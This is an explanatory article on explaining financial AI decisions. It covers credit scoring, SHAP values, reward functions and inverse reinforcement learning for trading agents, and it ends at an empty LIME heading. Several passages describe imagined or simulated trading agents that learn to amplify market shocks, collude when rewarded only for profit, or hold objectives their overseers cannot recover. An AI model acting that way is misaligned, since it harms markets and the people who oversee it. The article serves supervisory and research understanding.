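# Explaining AI decisions in financial services, and what scenario testing can show

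## What does it mean to explain a financial AI system's decision?

Banks, insurers and trading firms use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent and when to buy or sell. Many of these systems learn their behaviour from data, so nobody at the firm wrote down the rule that produced a given decision. Explainability is the extent to which people can account for a system's output to a particular audience. The definition includes the audience because official bodies disagree mainly about who has to understand. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that there is no commonly agreed definition. US agencies ask how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD asks whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about, and the UK's Prudential Regulation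 Authority asks how far anyone can explain a model's workings in non-technical terms. A credit model could therefore meet the US definition without meeting the OECD's.

### Three kinds of system

A lender that scores loan applicants usually relies on supervised learning, in which a program takes the records and outcomes of past loans and adjusts itself until its predictions fit those outcomes. The inputs can include data that seem unrelated to credit. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) describes a study of online lenders by Berg and colleagues in which traces such as an applicant's operating system and email provider separated good borrowers from bad at least as well as a credit bureau's score. The lender's staff choose the outcome to predict (such as default within twelve months), the inputs, the type of model, the penalty for each kind of error and the cut-off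 for refusing applicants. The program learns how much each input counts and how the inputs combine. If the model puts an applicant's chance of default at 8% and the lender refuses everyone above 6%, a full explanation of the refusal covers both how the program arrived at 8% and why staff set the cut-off at 6%.

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined a trading algorithm called Val that looks for assets priced away from their fair value. Val's developers first train it on past prices and any relevant readable data until it works as a simulation of the market. They then add its own profits, losses and risk, along with limits that force it out of a position when losses grow too large. Finally, they refine it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and receives a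 numerical reward for the results. In Hall's version, a human evaluator repeatedly picks the better of two alternatives, and the reward shifts to match those choices. Val learns what a fair price looks like, and when and how much to trade, using the data, risk limits and initial measure of success that its developers set.

Hall said he saw no such agents in the market in 2024. As he understood it, firms used deep learning to find trading signals and then ran those signals through older, more predictable algorithms. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that finance was likely to move quickly towards agents that devise and execute strategies themselves. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports her saying that, for now, trading firms use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

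Financial firms already use language-model agents in the back office. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and it becomes an agent when a firm connects it to tools and lets it carry out a series of actions. For example, an agent that vets a company applying for a bank account might read the registration papers and the ownership chart, search the press, and then open the account, ask for another document or pass the file to a member of staff. Institutions in Hong Kong are giving priority to this sort of work, including identity checks and anti-money-laundering controls, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, a news report on a survey by the city's Academy of Finance.

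This agent usually has two sets of designers. The vendor of the model chose the training data, the training method and the quantity that training maximised, which the bank may not know in detail. The bank writes the instructions, picks the tools and decides which actions need a person's approval. The model learned during the vendor's training how much an unfavourable news story should count against a clean registry entry, and the bank may have written no rule for this. The bank's instruction to "refer doubtful cases" is another input to the model.

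### The parts of a trading agent

Four terms describe what goes on inside an agent such as Val. Suppose a bond trades at 98 and Val estimates its fair price at 100.

The *objective*, or reward function, is the quantity that training maximises. In this example, it is each day's profit minus a penalty for the size of the position. If Val buys £10 million of the bond, it pays fees and its order pushes the price up a little, so the first day's reward might be −£20,000.

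The *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward that follows from a situation or an action. Developers commonly write that total as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is one day's reward and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. If Val's estimate is plus £90,000 for buying and zero for doing nothing, it buys. Someone who knew the objective and saw only the first day's loss would take the purchase for a mistake. (Usage varies. Hall at one point writes "value function" for the goal that a programmer sets, which reinforcement-learning researchers would call the objective.)

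The *policy* is the rule that determines what the agent does given what it observes, such as how much to buy at a certain price with a certain amount already in the portfolio. Supervisors often call it the reaction function. Hall points out that we predict other people by knowing their reaction functions, even though we can't read their neurons.

The *environment model* is the agent's learned representation of how the market responds to events and to the agent's own orders. Here it predicts that buying £10 million of the bond will raise the price slightly and that the price will later drift towards 100. Some agents have no separate environment model, and whatever they have learned about the market is part of the value function or the policy.

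When Val buys a bond it should not have bought, the cause may be a badly chosen objective, a poor estimate of future reward or a false picture of the market, and each needs a different remedy. Developers know the objective best because they wrote its first version, but Hall warns that refining it through human feedback leaves a reward function that nobody knows. Inferring that function from the agent's trades is difficult because different objectives can lead to the same trades.

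### Readable models and added explanations

Some models need no separate explanation. A traditional credit scorecard might start every applicant at 500 points, add 40 for five years with one employer, subtract 60 for a recent missed payment, and refuse anyone below 520. An applicant with the long job and the missed payment scores 480 and is refused, and the card shows why. Models whose structure a person can read directly are called *inherently interpretable models*. Evite and colleagues observe that lenders still commonly use them in regulated credit because auditors can check them easily.

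A *post-hoc explanation* is an account that a separate method produces after a model has made its decision. One common type, *feature attribution*, divides a prediction among the inputs, showing for example how much of a score came from income and how much from existing debt. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome, such as £3,000 less debt. Firms have also begun to use language models to turn the numbers into a paragraph for call-centre staff or a compliance officer.

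An explanation method added to a model can be wrong about how the model decides. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, and the generated letter gives high debts relative to income as the reason. An analyst halves the debts in the file and reruns the model, but the score hardly changes. She then changes the email provider, and the applicant passes. The letter was *plausible*, since any loan officer would have believed it, but it lacked *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision. Evite and colleagues, citing work by Jacovi and Goldberg, raise this concern about language-model explanation layers in particular. Most readers would have found the faithful explanation ("your email provider") absurd, so a reader's approval is poor evidence that an explanation is true.

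Hall has a related objection to simplified accounts of trading algorithms. Several simplified accounts can fit one neural network, and one account can fit several subtly different networks. He concludes that a manager who runs a complex model must understand more than its simplified version. If a difference between the model and its simplified version causes harm, he holds the manager responsible for that difference.

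### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose a small importer asks its bank for a currency forward, a contract to buy dollars in three months at a price fixed today. The bank's automated system, which prices the trade and checks the client's credit, rejects the request.

The importer's finance director asks why her company was refused and what it would have to change. A counterfactual explanation suits her well, provided it is accurate. According to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin on a review of good and bad practice by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator also wants customers to understand when a firm is using AI, what role it plays, what its limitations are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA accepts that firms cannot always explain a complex system in technical detail, and it criticises technical explanations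 that customers cannot follow.

A model validator, working independently of the team that built a bank's model, checks whether the model is sound and will hold up on clients and markets that were missing from its training data. This work is part of model risk management, the bank's process for documenting, validating and monitoring the models it relies on. Validators have traditionally tried to trace how inputs become outputs. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at industry meetings in late 2025 said this was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These participants were regulated firms, which bear the cost of validation, so they have a stake in how it is done.

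The trading manager is more interested in the next hundred clients than in this one. She wants to know whether the system will turn everyone away if the dollar jumps this afternoon, and when she should switch it off. She needs to know how the system would decide across a range of conditions, including ones that have not occurred yet, so telling her that the importer needed £50,000 more in cash does not help.

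The supervisor asks whether the bank can show that this refusal was lawful and prudent, and who is accountable for it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. Supervisors also look across firms, and would want to know whether other banks' systems might refuse the same kind of client at the same time. The law requires answers to some of these questions.

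Evite and colleagues asked twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, how explainability ranks against other demands. Accuracy and compliance came first. The interviewees saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was. They thought ease of understanding affected whether staff would trust the system, use it and defend its decisions. The study is a preprint with a small sample, but the order of priorities is believable, because a clear explanation of a bad credit model would not make anyone want to use it.

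### Scenario tests and stress tests

The trading manager's question is about future situations, and one way to approach it is to construct them. In a *scenario test*, testers run a system in a constructed situation and record what it does. A *stress test* is a scenario test under severe but plausible conditions, such as a 20% fall in share prices in one day.

People run these tests for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to check losses. A firm puts its trading agent through the 20% fall, finds that it loses £30 million, compares this with £100 million of capital and concludes that the firm would survive. The other is to learn how the system responds. Two agents could each lose £30 million in that scenario, one by selling everything in the first hour, which adds to the fall, and the other by holding on throughout. To tell them apart, the tester has to record their orders. To learn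 what set off the selling, she has to run the scenario again with one thing changed, for instance with the same fall in prices but twice as many buyers in the market.

The Bank of England is doing both kinds of work. After a parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests, Breeden (2026) replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover a broad range of outcomes. That work concerns the size of the shock and the damage. She wrote that the Bank is separately running simulations with foreign counterparts to find the conditions under which AI trading agents herd, meaning that they all buy or sell together and so deepen a crisis. By June she had named the partners as the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International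 Settlements, and said the aim was to find which aspects of an agent's design drive herding.

### How many firms use AI, and how well they say they understand it

The main British evidence is a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed, which may explain some of the rise, and that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire.

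Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting future plans, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

Surveys elsewhere give lower figures for agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put the share of finance firms using them at 52%, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026 and found 30%, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The Academy of Finance survey, also from Hong Kong in 2026, found 13%, and more than half of the institutions in it named explainability and operational risk as the main challenges with agents. The range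 from 13% to 80% probably reflects differences in sampling and in what firms count as an agent more than differences in actual use.

The two latest British surveys measured firms' understanding of their AI differently, so their results don't show a trend, and both rely on firms' descriptions of themselves. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. In the 2026 edition, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. This gap affects important decisions, because outside suppliers provide 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rate as highly material. For that highly material group, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's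 assurances and on contract terms.

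## Why are the objectives, values and market models of trading systems hard to read?

A firm that builds its own trading agent has the code, the training data and every number in the network, but may still be unable to say what the agent is aiming at. This is partly because only the objective starts as something a person wrote. Training produces the value function and the environment model as large sets of unlabelled numbers.

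### The written reward and the behaviour it produces

A written objective can be short. Kolm and Ritter, in *Modern Perspectives on Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, build one for an investor who dislikes risk:

R = δw − (κ/2)(δw − μ̂)²

Here δw is the change in the agent's wealth over one period, μ̂ is an estimate of the average change, and κ sets how heavily the developers penalise variation. If κ = 0.1 and the average gain is 2, a gain of 12 scores 12 − 5 = 7, and a loss of 8 scores −8 − 5 = −13. Anyone who knows school algebra can check what this formula rewards, and can see that, oddly, it penalises an unusually large profit as much as an equally unusual loss.

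An objective's formula doesn't show which trades will score well, because that depends on the market. Hall compared Val, his imagined value trader, with Flo, an imagined agent that trades on order flow, the pattern of everyone else's buying and selling. If a bond is already cheap but a large fund still has more to sell, Val buys, while Flo sells and pushes the price further from fair value. (High-frequency trading algorithms already do something similar over short periods, for instance by submitting small orders and watching the response.) A sudden change in supply and demand hurts Val. Hall worried that Flo could learn to profit from such changes, and then to make them bigger, and that its trades on an ordinary day wouldn't reveal this.

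Flo, like Val, was a possible future system. Hall cited a survey by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, which found that proprietary traders mostly used linear and logistic regression, much simpler methods than Val or Flo would need.

Val and Flo could share the same written reward, such as profit less a penalty for risk. The firm would not have written "amplify shocks" into it. Whether amplifying a shock is profitable depends on how other traders react, so a reader cannot tell from the formula. Hall also cites simulations in which agents learned to collude when rewarded only for profit, and he wanted stress tests used to search for hidden incentives of this kind.

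An agent can also fail to pursue the reward that its developers wrote. Training may stop too early, or the training data may contain no crisis, so the agent's trades in a crisis depend on how the network extrapolates from calmer days. A risk manager who asks what an agent is pursuing therefore needs to know both the reward its developers wrote and the reward that would best explain its behavior.

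Developers use human feedback because they can't put what they want into an equation, so there isn't even a formula for the reward. The reward comes from an evaluator's choices between pairs of behaviours, which is why Hall warns that nobody knows the result. If the adjusted reward is itself a neural network, it is as hard to read as the agent.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much such comparisons could establish with unlimited data. In one standard model of a fallible evaluator, she prefers behaviour 2 to behaviour 1 with probability e^G₂ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂), where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two behaviours. If behaviour 2 is better by one unit of reward, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 4.6 units, 99% of the time. Her error rate therefore shows how large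 the gap is. If she compares every possible fragment of behaviour often enough, her choices determine the reward for everything that can happen. An evaluator who never made a mistake would reveal less, because her choices would only rank the behaviours.

No trading firm could collect that much data, and real evaluators may not make mistakes in this convenient pattern. The pairs are also selective, because in Hall's account Val offers the evaluator two alternatives that fit its current model, so she never judges a crisis trade that Val would not have proposed.

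### Values stored in weights

The value function follows from an equation named after Richard Bellman, the mathematician who wrote the founding work on value functions. Kolm and Ritter give it in this form:

q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ max q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the agent's current situation (prices, signals, its holding), a is the action it takes, r is the reward for this step, and s′ is the next situation. The term p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability of that next situation and reward, given the current situation and action, and Σ adds up over all the possibilities. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards. The maximum is over a′, the actions open to the agent at the next step. The value of an action is therefore the average, over these possibilities, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on.

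Val's estimate of £90,000 for buying its bond included a first-day loss of £20,000. With γ at 0.99, the equation implies a value of about £111,000 for the position Val will be in tomorrow. The network outputs only the £90,000 figure. An agent that expected to gain £40,000 today and valued tomorrow's position at about £50,500 would output the same figure for a quite different reason.

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning stores its values in a table that a person can read. *Deep Reinforcement Trading with Predictable Returns* (Brini and Tantari, 2021) describes these tabular methods, which keep one entry for every pair of situation and action. After each trade, the program moves the relevant entry slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next entry. An analyst who wanted to know the value of selling 100 shares at a price of 40 could look up that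 entry.

When the problem is small enough, an agent's learned values can be nearly as readable without a table. Kolm and Ritter trained an agent to trade a security whose price tends to return to a fixed level. The agent observed only the price and its own holding. They plotted the learned value of five possible trades against the price, starting from a holding of zero. At each price, the highest line shows which trade the agent will choose. Near the fixed level, it doesn't trade. Further away it trades 100 shares, and beyond that 200. The plot makes this strategy clear, even though nobody had told the agent about the price's tendency to return or the cost of trading.

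Real trading problems have too many variables for a table. The situation may include dozens of figures from the order book and every signal the firm believes is predictive. Kolm and Ritter consider tables suitable for classroom examples and proofs of concept. They note that even backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, too many to solve exactly. Developers therefore replace the table with a neural network, written Q(s, a; θ), where θ represents its weights.

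The value of selling in a crisis is spread across many of the weights in θ, and each weight contributes to many estimates, so an adjustment that the program makes after a calm day can also change the estimate for a crash. An analyst can obtain the value of any one action by feeding the situation into the network, but she can't read the values from a list, so she has to know in advance which situations to test. Brini and Tantari point out that networks generalise well to new situations, whereas tables do not. However, a network's estimate for a crash that was not in its training data has the same format as its estimate for an ordinary day, so the analyst can't tell from the figure that it is a guess.

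The way networks learn adds another difficulty. The target for each adjustment includes the network's own current estimate of what comes next, so an early error can feed into later estimates. Brini and Tantari report that this training can be unstable, and that developers steady it by drawing at random on a store of past experience and by holding a copy of the network fixed for a while. Other methods avoid the problem by adjusting the policy directly, but an agent built that way may have no table-like set of action values to examine.

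Analysts have had more success where they already knew the right answer, which they don't in a live market. Kolm and Ritter trained another agent to hedge an option, a contract whose value depends on a share price. They did not give it the contract's terms, the share's volatility or the standard pricing formula. With trading costs set to zero, the agent's holding of shares closely followed the hedge taught in business schools, so they could recognise what the network had learned. Brini and Tantari likewise built an artificial market with an exact solution to measure how close their agents came to it.

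### Working backwards from trades

If nobody can read an agent's objective from its weights, an analyst can try to infer it from the agent's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods look for a reward that would explain the behaviour observed. An early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by Ng and Russell (2000), begins by describing the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set is never empty, because a reward that is the same for every outcome makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour.

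Discarding such trivial answers still leaves rewards that differ where it matters. Suppose an agent makes a single decision each day, to hold a position or sell it, and two candidate objectives, A and B, assign these rewards:

| Market | Holding, under A and B | Selling, under A | Selling, under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin (few buyers and sellers) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crisis | 0 | −2 | +5 |

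An agent that maximises A holds in every market, while one that maximises B holds in calm and thin markets but sells in a crisis, when its selling does the most damage. An analyst with records of 1,000 calm days cannot use them to tell which objective an agent has, because an agent with either objective would hold on all of those days. If she thought A was four times as likely as B before seeing the records, she should still think so afterwards. Another 10,000 calm days, or any number of thin ones, would not change her estimate.

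The agent's behavior in a crisis would distinguish objective A from objective B. If the agent always takes the best action, one sale in a crisis rules out A and one decision to hold rules out B. The evidence is weaker if the agent's choices are partly random. Suppose it picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. In a crisis, it would sell 12% of the time under objective A and more than 99% of the time under objective B, so one sale multiplies the odds of B over A by about eight.

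Even this does not establish the figure of +5, because an agent that always takes the best action would also sell if the reward for selling were +0.1. If the agent randomises, we could infer from how often it sells over many crises how far the reward for selling exceeds the reward for holding. We still could not infer the level of either reward, because adding 100 to both would not change the agent's behaviour.

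Skalse and colleagues prove in general that observing an agent that always acts optimally leaves its reward almost unconstrained in situations it never visits. The only limit is that the rewards for steps leading to those situations must not make it worthwhile to go there. Trading records sometimes have gaps because the market did not produce a crisis while anyone was recording. Other gaps occur because the agent avoids a situation. For example, an agent that closes all its positions every evening never shows how it would value an overnight loss.

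### Different rewards, identical behaviour everywhere

Filling the gaps would not be enough, because real trading decisions have consequences on later days. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied changes to a reward that leave the best policy as it was. One family of changes has the form

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where R is the original reward, R′ is the new one, and Φ (the "potential") is any function that attaches a number to each situation. As before, s is the situation before the action and s′ the one after.

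To see why behaviour stays the same, let Φ be −5 when the agent holds a bond and 0 when it doesn't, with γ at 0.99. Buying the bond then adds −4.95 to the reward, each further day of holding adds 0.05, and selling adds 5. If the agent buys, holds for a day and then sells, the additions discounted to the first day are −4.95 + 0.0495 + 4.9005, which is zero. Every course of action that starts without a bond gives the same total, because each day's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent therefore has no reason to change its trades, even though someone reading R′ would conclude that its author badly wanted the agent to avoid bonds.

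Developers use this trick to give an agent hints during training without altering its goal, but it also makes the goal harder to recover afterwards. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

An analyst who studies one particular market faces a wider set of candidates. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all of them for an agent that mostly takes good actions but keeps some randomness. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in situation s, let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that s′ comes next, and let λ be the degree of randomness. Choose any function v at all. Then the reward

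f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, and v is the agent's value function. The observed policy places no restriction on v, so there is one candidate reward for every value function that anyone could write down.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With calm, thin and crisis markets and two actions in each, the reward consists of six numbers. A complete record of behaviour supplies only three, the probability of selling in each market, since the probability of holding is whatever remains. That leaves three numbers undetermined, for the same reason that Val's £90,000 was ambiguous. An action's value is the sum of its immediate reward and the value of what it leads to later, and behaviour reflects only that sum.

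### Data that narrow the set

Cao and colleagues also show how to separate the two parts of the sum. Suppose the agents at two trading desks have the same objective but different discount rates. A payment next month counts for more at the patient desk than at the impatient one, while a payment today counts equally at both, so differences in their trades help distinguish immediate rewards from later ones. Observing an agent with the same objective in two markets that respond differently to its actions can also separate the parts. If the two desks or markets differ enough, observing both determines the reward up to an additive constant.

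There is an exact test for whether observing an agent in two markets is enough to identify its reward, and *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates it in terms of potentials. If altering the reward with a potential suited to the first market gives the same result as altering it with another potential suited to the second, the original and altered rewards fit the data equally well. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers pairs and trios of agents and finds a degree of freedom in the reward that observing their policies can never remove. This is harmless if it is only a constant, since adding a constant to every reward changes no decision.

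The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in a trading firm. It requires knowing how each market responds to every action and how random each agent is. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two cases are only slightly different, small errors in estimating behaviour can become large errors in the reward. The agents must also share an objective that doesn't change, and Hall thinks that agents learning alongside one another could change each other's rewards. Most importantly, every situation must appear many times in the records. Comparing two desks with different discount rates would help with the ambiguity that comes from potentials, but if both desks had traded only in calm markets, A and B would be as hard to tell apart as before.

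Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity about an agent's reward does no harm as long as all the rewards that fit its observed behaviour lead to the same outcome in the intended use. A firm that wants to copy a trader in the market where it observed him can usually use any of these rewards, but a supervisor who wants to predict what an agent will do in a new market needs the right one. Cao and colleagues link this to Robert Lucas's criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when the rules of the economy change, so a pattern fitted to past decisions will give misleading forecasts.

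Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from an agent's behaviour can mislead badly when conditions change. Suppose the price is equally likely to rise or fall, and an agent buys because buying has an average reward of 1 while doing nothing has a reward of 0. The reward for buying could be 2 if the price rises and 0 if it falls, or 12 if it rises and −10 if it falls. Both average 1, so they lead to the same purchases. If the price then starts falling 80% of the time, the first reward averages +0.4 and the agent keeps buying, while the second averages −5.6 and the agent stops. Under their theorem, wherever the odds differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value in the new one. The result depends on rewards that vary with what happens next, as trading profits do.

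### Attempts to infer what traders want

Researchers have tried inverse reinforcement learning on market data, mostly in simplified settings. *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2019) studies an expert agent placing orders on an exchange. To keep the number of situations manageable, it uses only the best price on each side of the limit order book, the exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. It tests each method on an expert with a simple linear reward and on one with a more complex and realistic reward.

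In this design, the researchers know the expert's reward, so they can check the method's answer. A supervisor applying the same method to a bank's agent would have nothing to check the answer against, and given the theorems, she should expect many other rewards to fit equally well. The method may still help rule out objectives. For example, if an agent sells heavily at a loss in every thin market, its objective is unlikely to be maximising today's profit.

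*Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces* (2019) moves the problem from the order book to compressed, learned representations of it. Agents can also learn to trade inside these representations, which makes the market model as hard to read as the objective.

### A market in sixteen numbers

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example of a trading agent trained entirely inside an artificial market. The researchers, from J.P. Morgan and the University of Delaware, built the market from neural networks so that they could train the agent without using a real exchange. Their data came from one stock on the Hong Kong exchange. They used 61 trading days from January to March 2018 to build the system and 19 days in April to test it.

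The first network compresses the order book. Its input is the three best prices on each side and the quantities on offer, over 40 successive updates spanning about seven seconds. The network learns to reduce these 480 figures to 16 and to reconstruct the original 480 from them. Once it does this well, the agent uses the 16 figures to represent the order book. A forecasting network then predicts the next 16 figures from recent ones and the latest trades, giving a range of possible outcomes rather than a single prediction. Another network predicts how much the price will move between one set of 16 figures and the next.

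The 16 figures are *latent* variables, meaning that training produced them and nobody defined them. None has to correspond to volatility, a shortage of buyers or anything else a trader has a word for. Training requires only that the figures together be good enough to rebuild the order book, and many different sets would do. If two of the figures were blended and the other networks adjusted to the change, the forecasts would be the same. There may therefore be no answer to the question of what the seventh figure means. An analyst who divided each figure into just ten bands to tabulate the agent's responses would need 10¹⁶ rows, before taking account of the agent's holding or recent trades.

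The objective was also partly learned. The reward was defined as trading profit, the agent's holding multiplied by the change in price, but during training the agent received a network's forecast of that profit. The researchers also rescaled the rewards and passed them through an S-shaped function, so equal increases in profit no longer added equal amounts to the reward. The agent therefore maximised something close to profit but not identical to it.

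The weakest part of the model is its account of how the market responds to the agent's own orders. Wei and colleagues describe the representation as causal, and they trained it on the effect of trades by treating each trade in the historical record as if their agent had made it. But when a large purchase comes just before a price rise, the purchase may have caused the rise, or the buyer may have anticipated it. A model trained on such records can wrongly attribute an anticipated rise to the purchase, and so overestimate how far the agent's own buying will move the price. Their test could not have exposed this error, because it ran the agent against recorded prices, which don't react to its orders.

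On four randomly chosen test days, the agent earned roughly 10% to 30% more than the average of two benchmark strategies. It did poorly in markets that swung back and forth, which the researchers attributed to a lack of examples, since such periods made up only about 16% of the training data. To explain its behaviour, they plotted its trades on a price chart and concluded that it sold near local peaks and bought near local troughs. This is a fair description of the policy over a short stretch of trading, but it does not identify what in the 16 figures signals a peak, so it does little to help predict what the agent will do when prices follow a different pattern.

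They also noticed a period when the agent placed smaller orders than a rival strategy, fell behind, and then pulled ahead when the price dropped. They attributed the smaller orders to its market model having predicted the risk. That may well be right, but the chart would look the same if the agent had placed small orders for another reason. Comparing the model's forecasts with the order sizes during that period would be a more direct check.

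A hidden market model also makes objectives harder to infer. Suppose an analyst observes the agent from the earlier example selling in a crisis. Under objective A, selling scores −2 and holding scores 0, so the sale appears to point to objective B. But an agent with objective A will also sell if its market model wrongly forecasts that holding will score −3. In that case, changing the reward would not correct the faulty forecast.

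## Can a credit decision be explained by the inputs that drove it?

Credit models are in one respect easier to examine than a trading agent that compresses the market into sixteen unnamed figures, because their inputs have names, such as income and missed payments. An analyst can change any of these inputs in an applicant's file and rerun the model. The most common post-hoc explanations rely on this. Some divide the predicted risk among the inputs, and others look for a change that would have led to an approval.

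Suppose a model predicts these chances of default, depending on whether an applicant has high debt and whether she recently missed a payment:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 4% | 8% |
| High debt | 14% | 40% |

One applicant has both high debt and a missed payment, and the lender refuses her because her risk is 40%. The lowest risk is 4%. High debt alone adds 10 points to that and a missed payment alone adds 4, which would bring her to 18%. The other 22 points appear only when the two problems occur together, so there is no obvious way to say how much of her 40% comes from debt.

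### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. To use it here, an analyst starts with an applicant who has neither problem and adds the problems one at a time. If she adds debt first, the risk rises from 4% to 14%, and the missed payment then raises it to 40%, so debt gets 10 points and the missed payment gets 26. If she adds the missed payment first, it gets 4 points and debt gets 32. Averaging the two orders gives debt 21 points and the missed payment 15, which splits the 22 shared points equally.

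With more inputs there are more orders to average. The general formula for the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the prediction when the analyst has switched only the inputs in S to the applicant's values. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, and Σ adds up the terms for every such set. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors with identical effects get equal shares, a contributor with no effect gets nothing, and each contributor's share of two combined projects is the sum of its shares of each.

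*SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies this rule to predictive models. The inputs outside S still need some value, and SHAP normally takes it from a reference group of applicants. In the common version, the program takes one member of the group, overwrites the inputs in S with the refused applicant's values, and runs the model. It repeats this for every member and averages the results to get v(S). The shares then satisfy an equation that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, write as

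f(x₀) = Φ₁(x₀) + … + Φ_d(x₀) + E(f(X))

where f(x₀) is the applicant's prediction, each Φ is one input's SHAP value, and E(f(X)) is the average prediction for the reference group.

How much each input contributes depends heavily on the reference group. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with a group in which half have high debt and nobody has missed a payment. Their average risk is 9%. Giving them all high debt raises it to 14%. Giving them all a missed payment while leaving their debt unchanged raises it to 24%, the average of 8% for those without high debt and 40% for those with it. If the lender changes debt first, debt accounts for 5 points of the increase and the missed payment for 26. If the lender changes the missed payment first, it accounts for 15 points and debt for 16.

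| Reference group | Average risk | Share for debt | Share for missed payment | Applicant's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 4% | 21 | 15 | 40% |
| Half have high debt, none missed a payment | 9% | 10.5 | 20.5 | 40% |

The main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to the missed payment, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both answers are correct. Half of the mixed group share the applicant's debt problem, so debt does less to set her apart from them.

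A lender can deal with part of this by choosing one reference group in advance, stating what it is and using it for every applicant. Staff then can't pick whichever group yields the most convenient reason, and the reasons an applicant receives don't change because different people applied that month. But the lender still has to choose the group, and US guidance on refusal notices allows comparison with either the average of all applicants or those who only just passed. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons. If she wants to know why others got a loan and she didn't, people who were approved seem the more natural comparison.

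SHAP values are also easy to mistake for predictions of what would happen if the applicant changed something. In the comparison with the mixed group, the missed payment accounts for 20.5 points and debt for 10.5. But clearing the debt would lower her risk by 32 points, from 40% to 8%, while removing the missed payment would lower it by only 26.

Calculating SHAP values exactly can also take a lot of computation, because twenty inputs form about a million possible sets and every added input doubles the number. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees, but for most other models the software has to estimate the shares from a sample. Mixing one person's inputs with another's can also produce files that no real applicant could submit, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The model's outputs for these files affect the SHAP values even though its training data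 contained nothing like them.

Despite these problems, researchers use Shapley values widely. *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management* (Bowden, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) lists applications to peer-to-peer lending, early warnings of financial trouble at Chinese manufacturers and efforts to reduce racial discrimination in loan decisions.

### LIME's local formula

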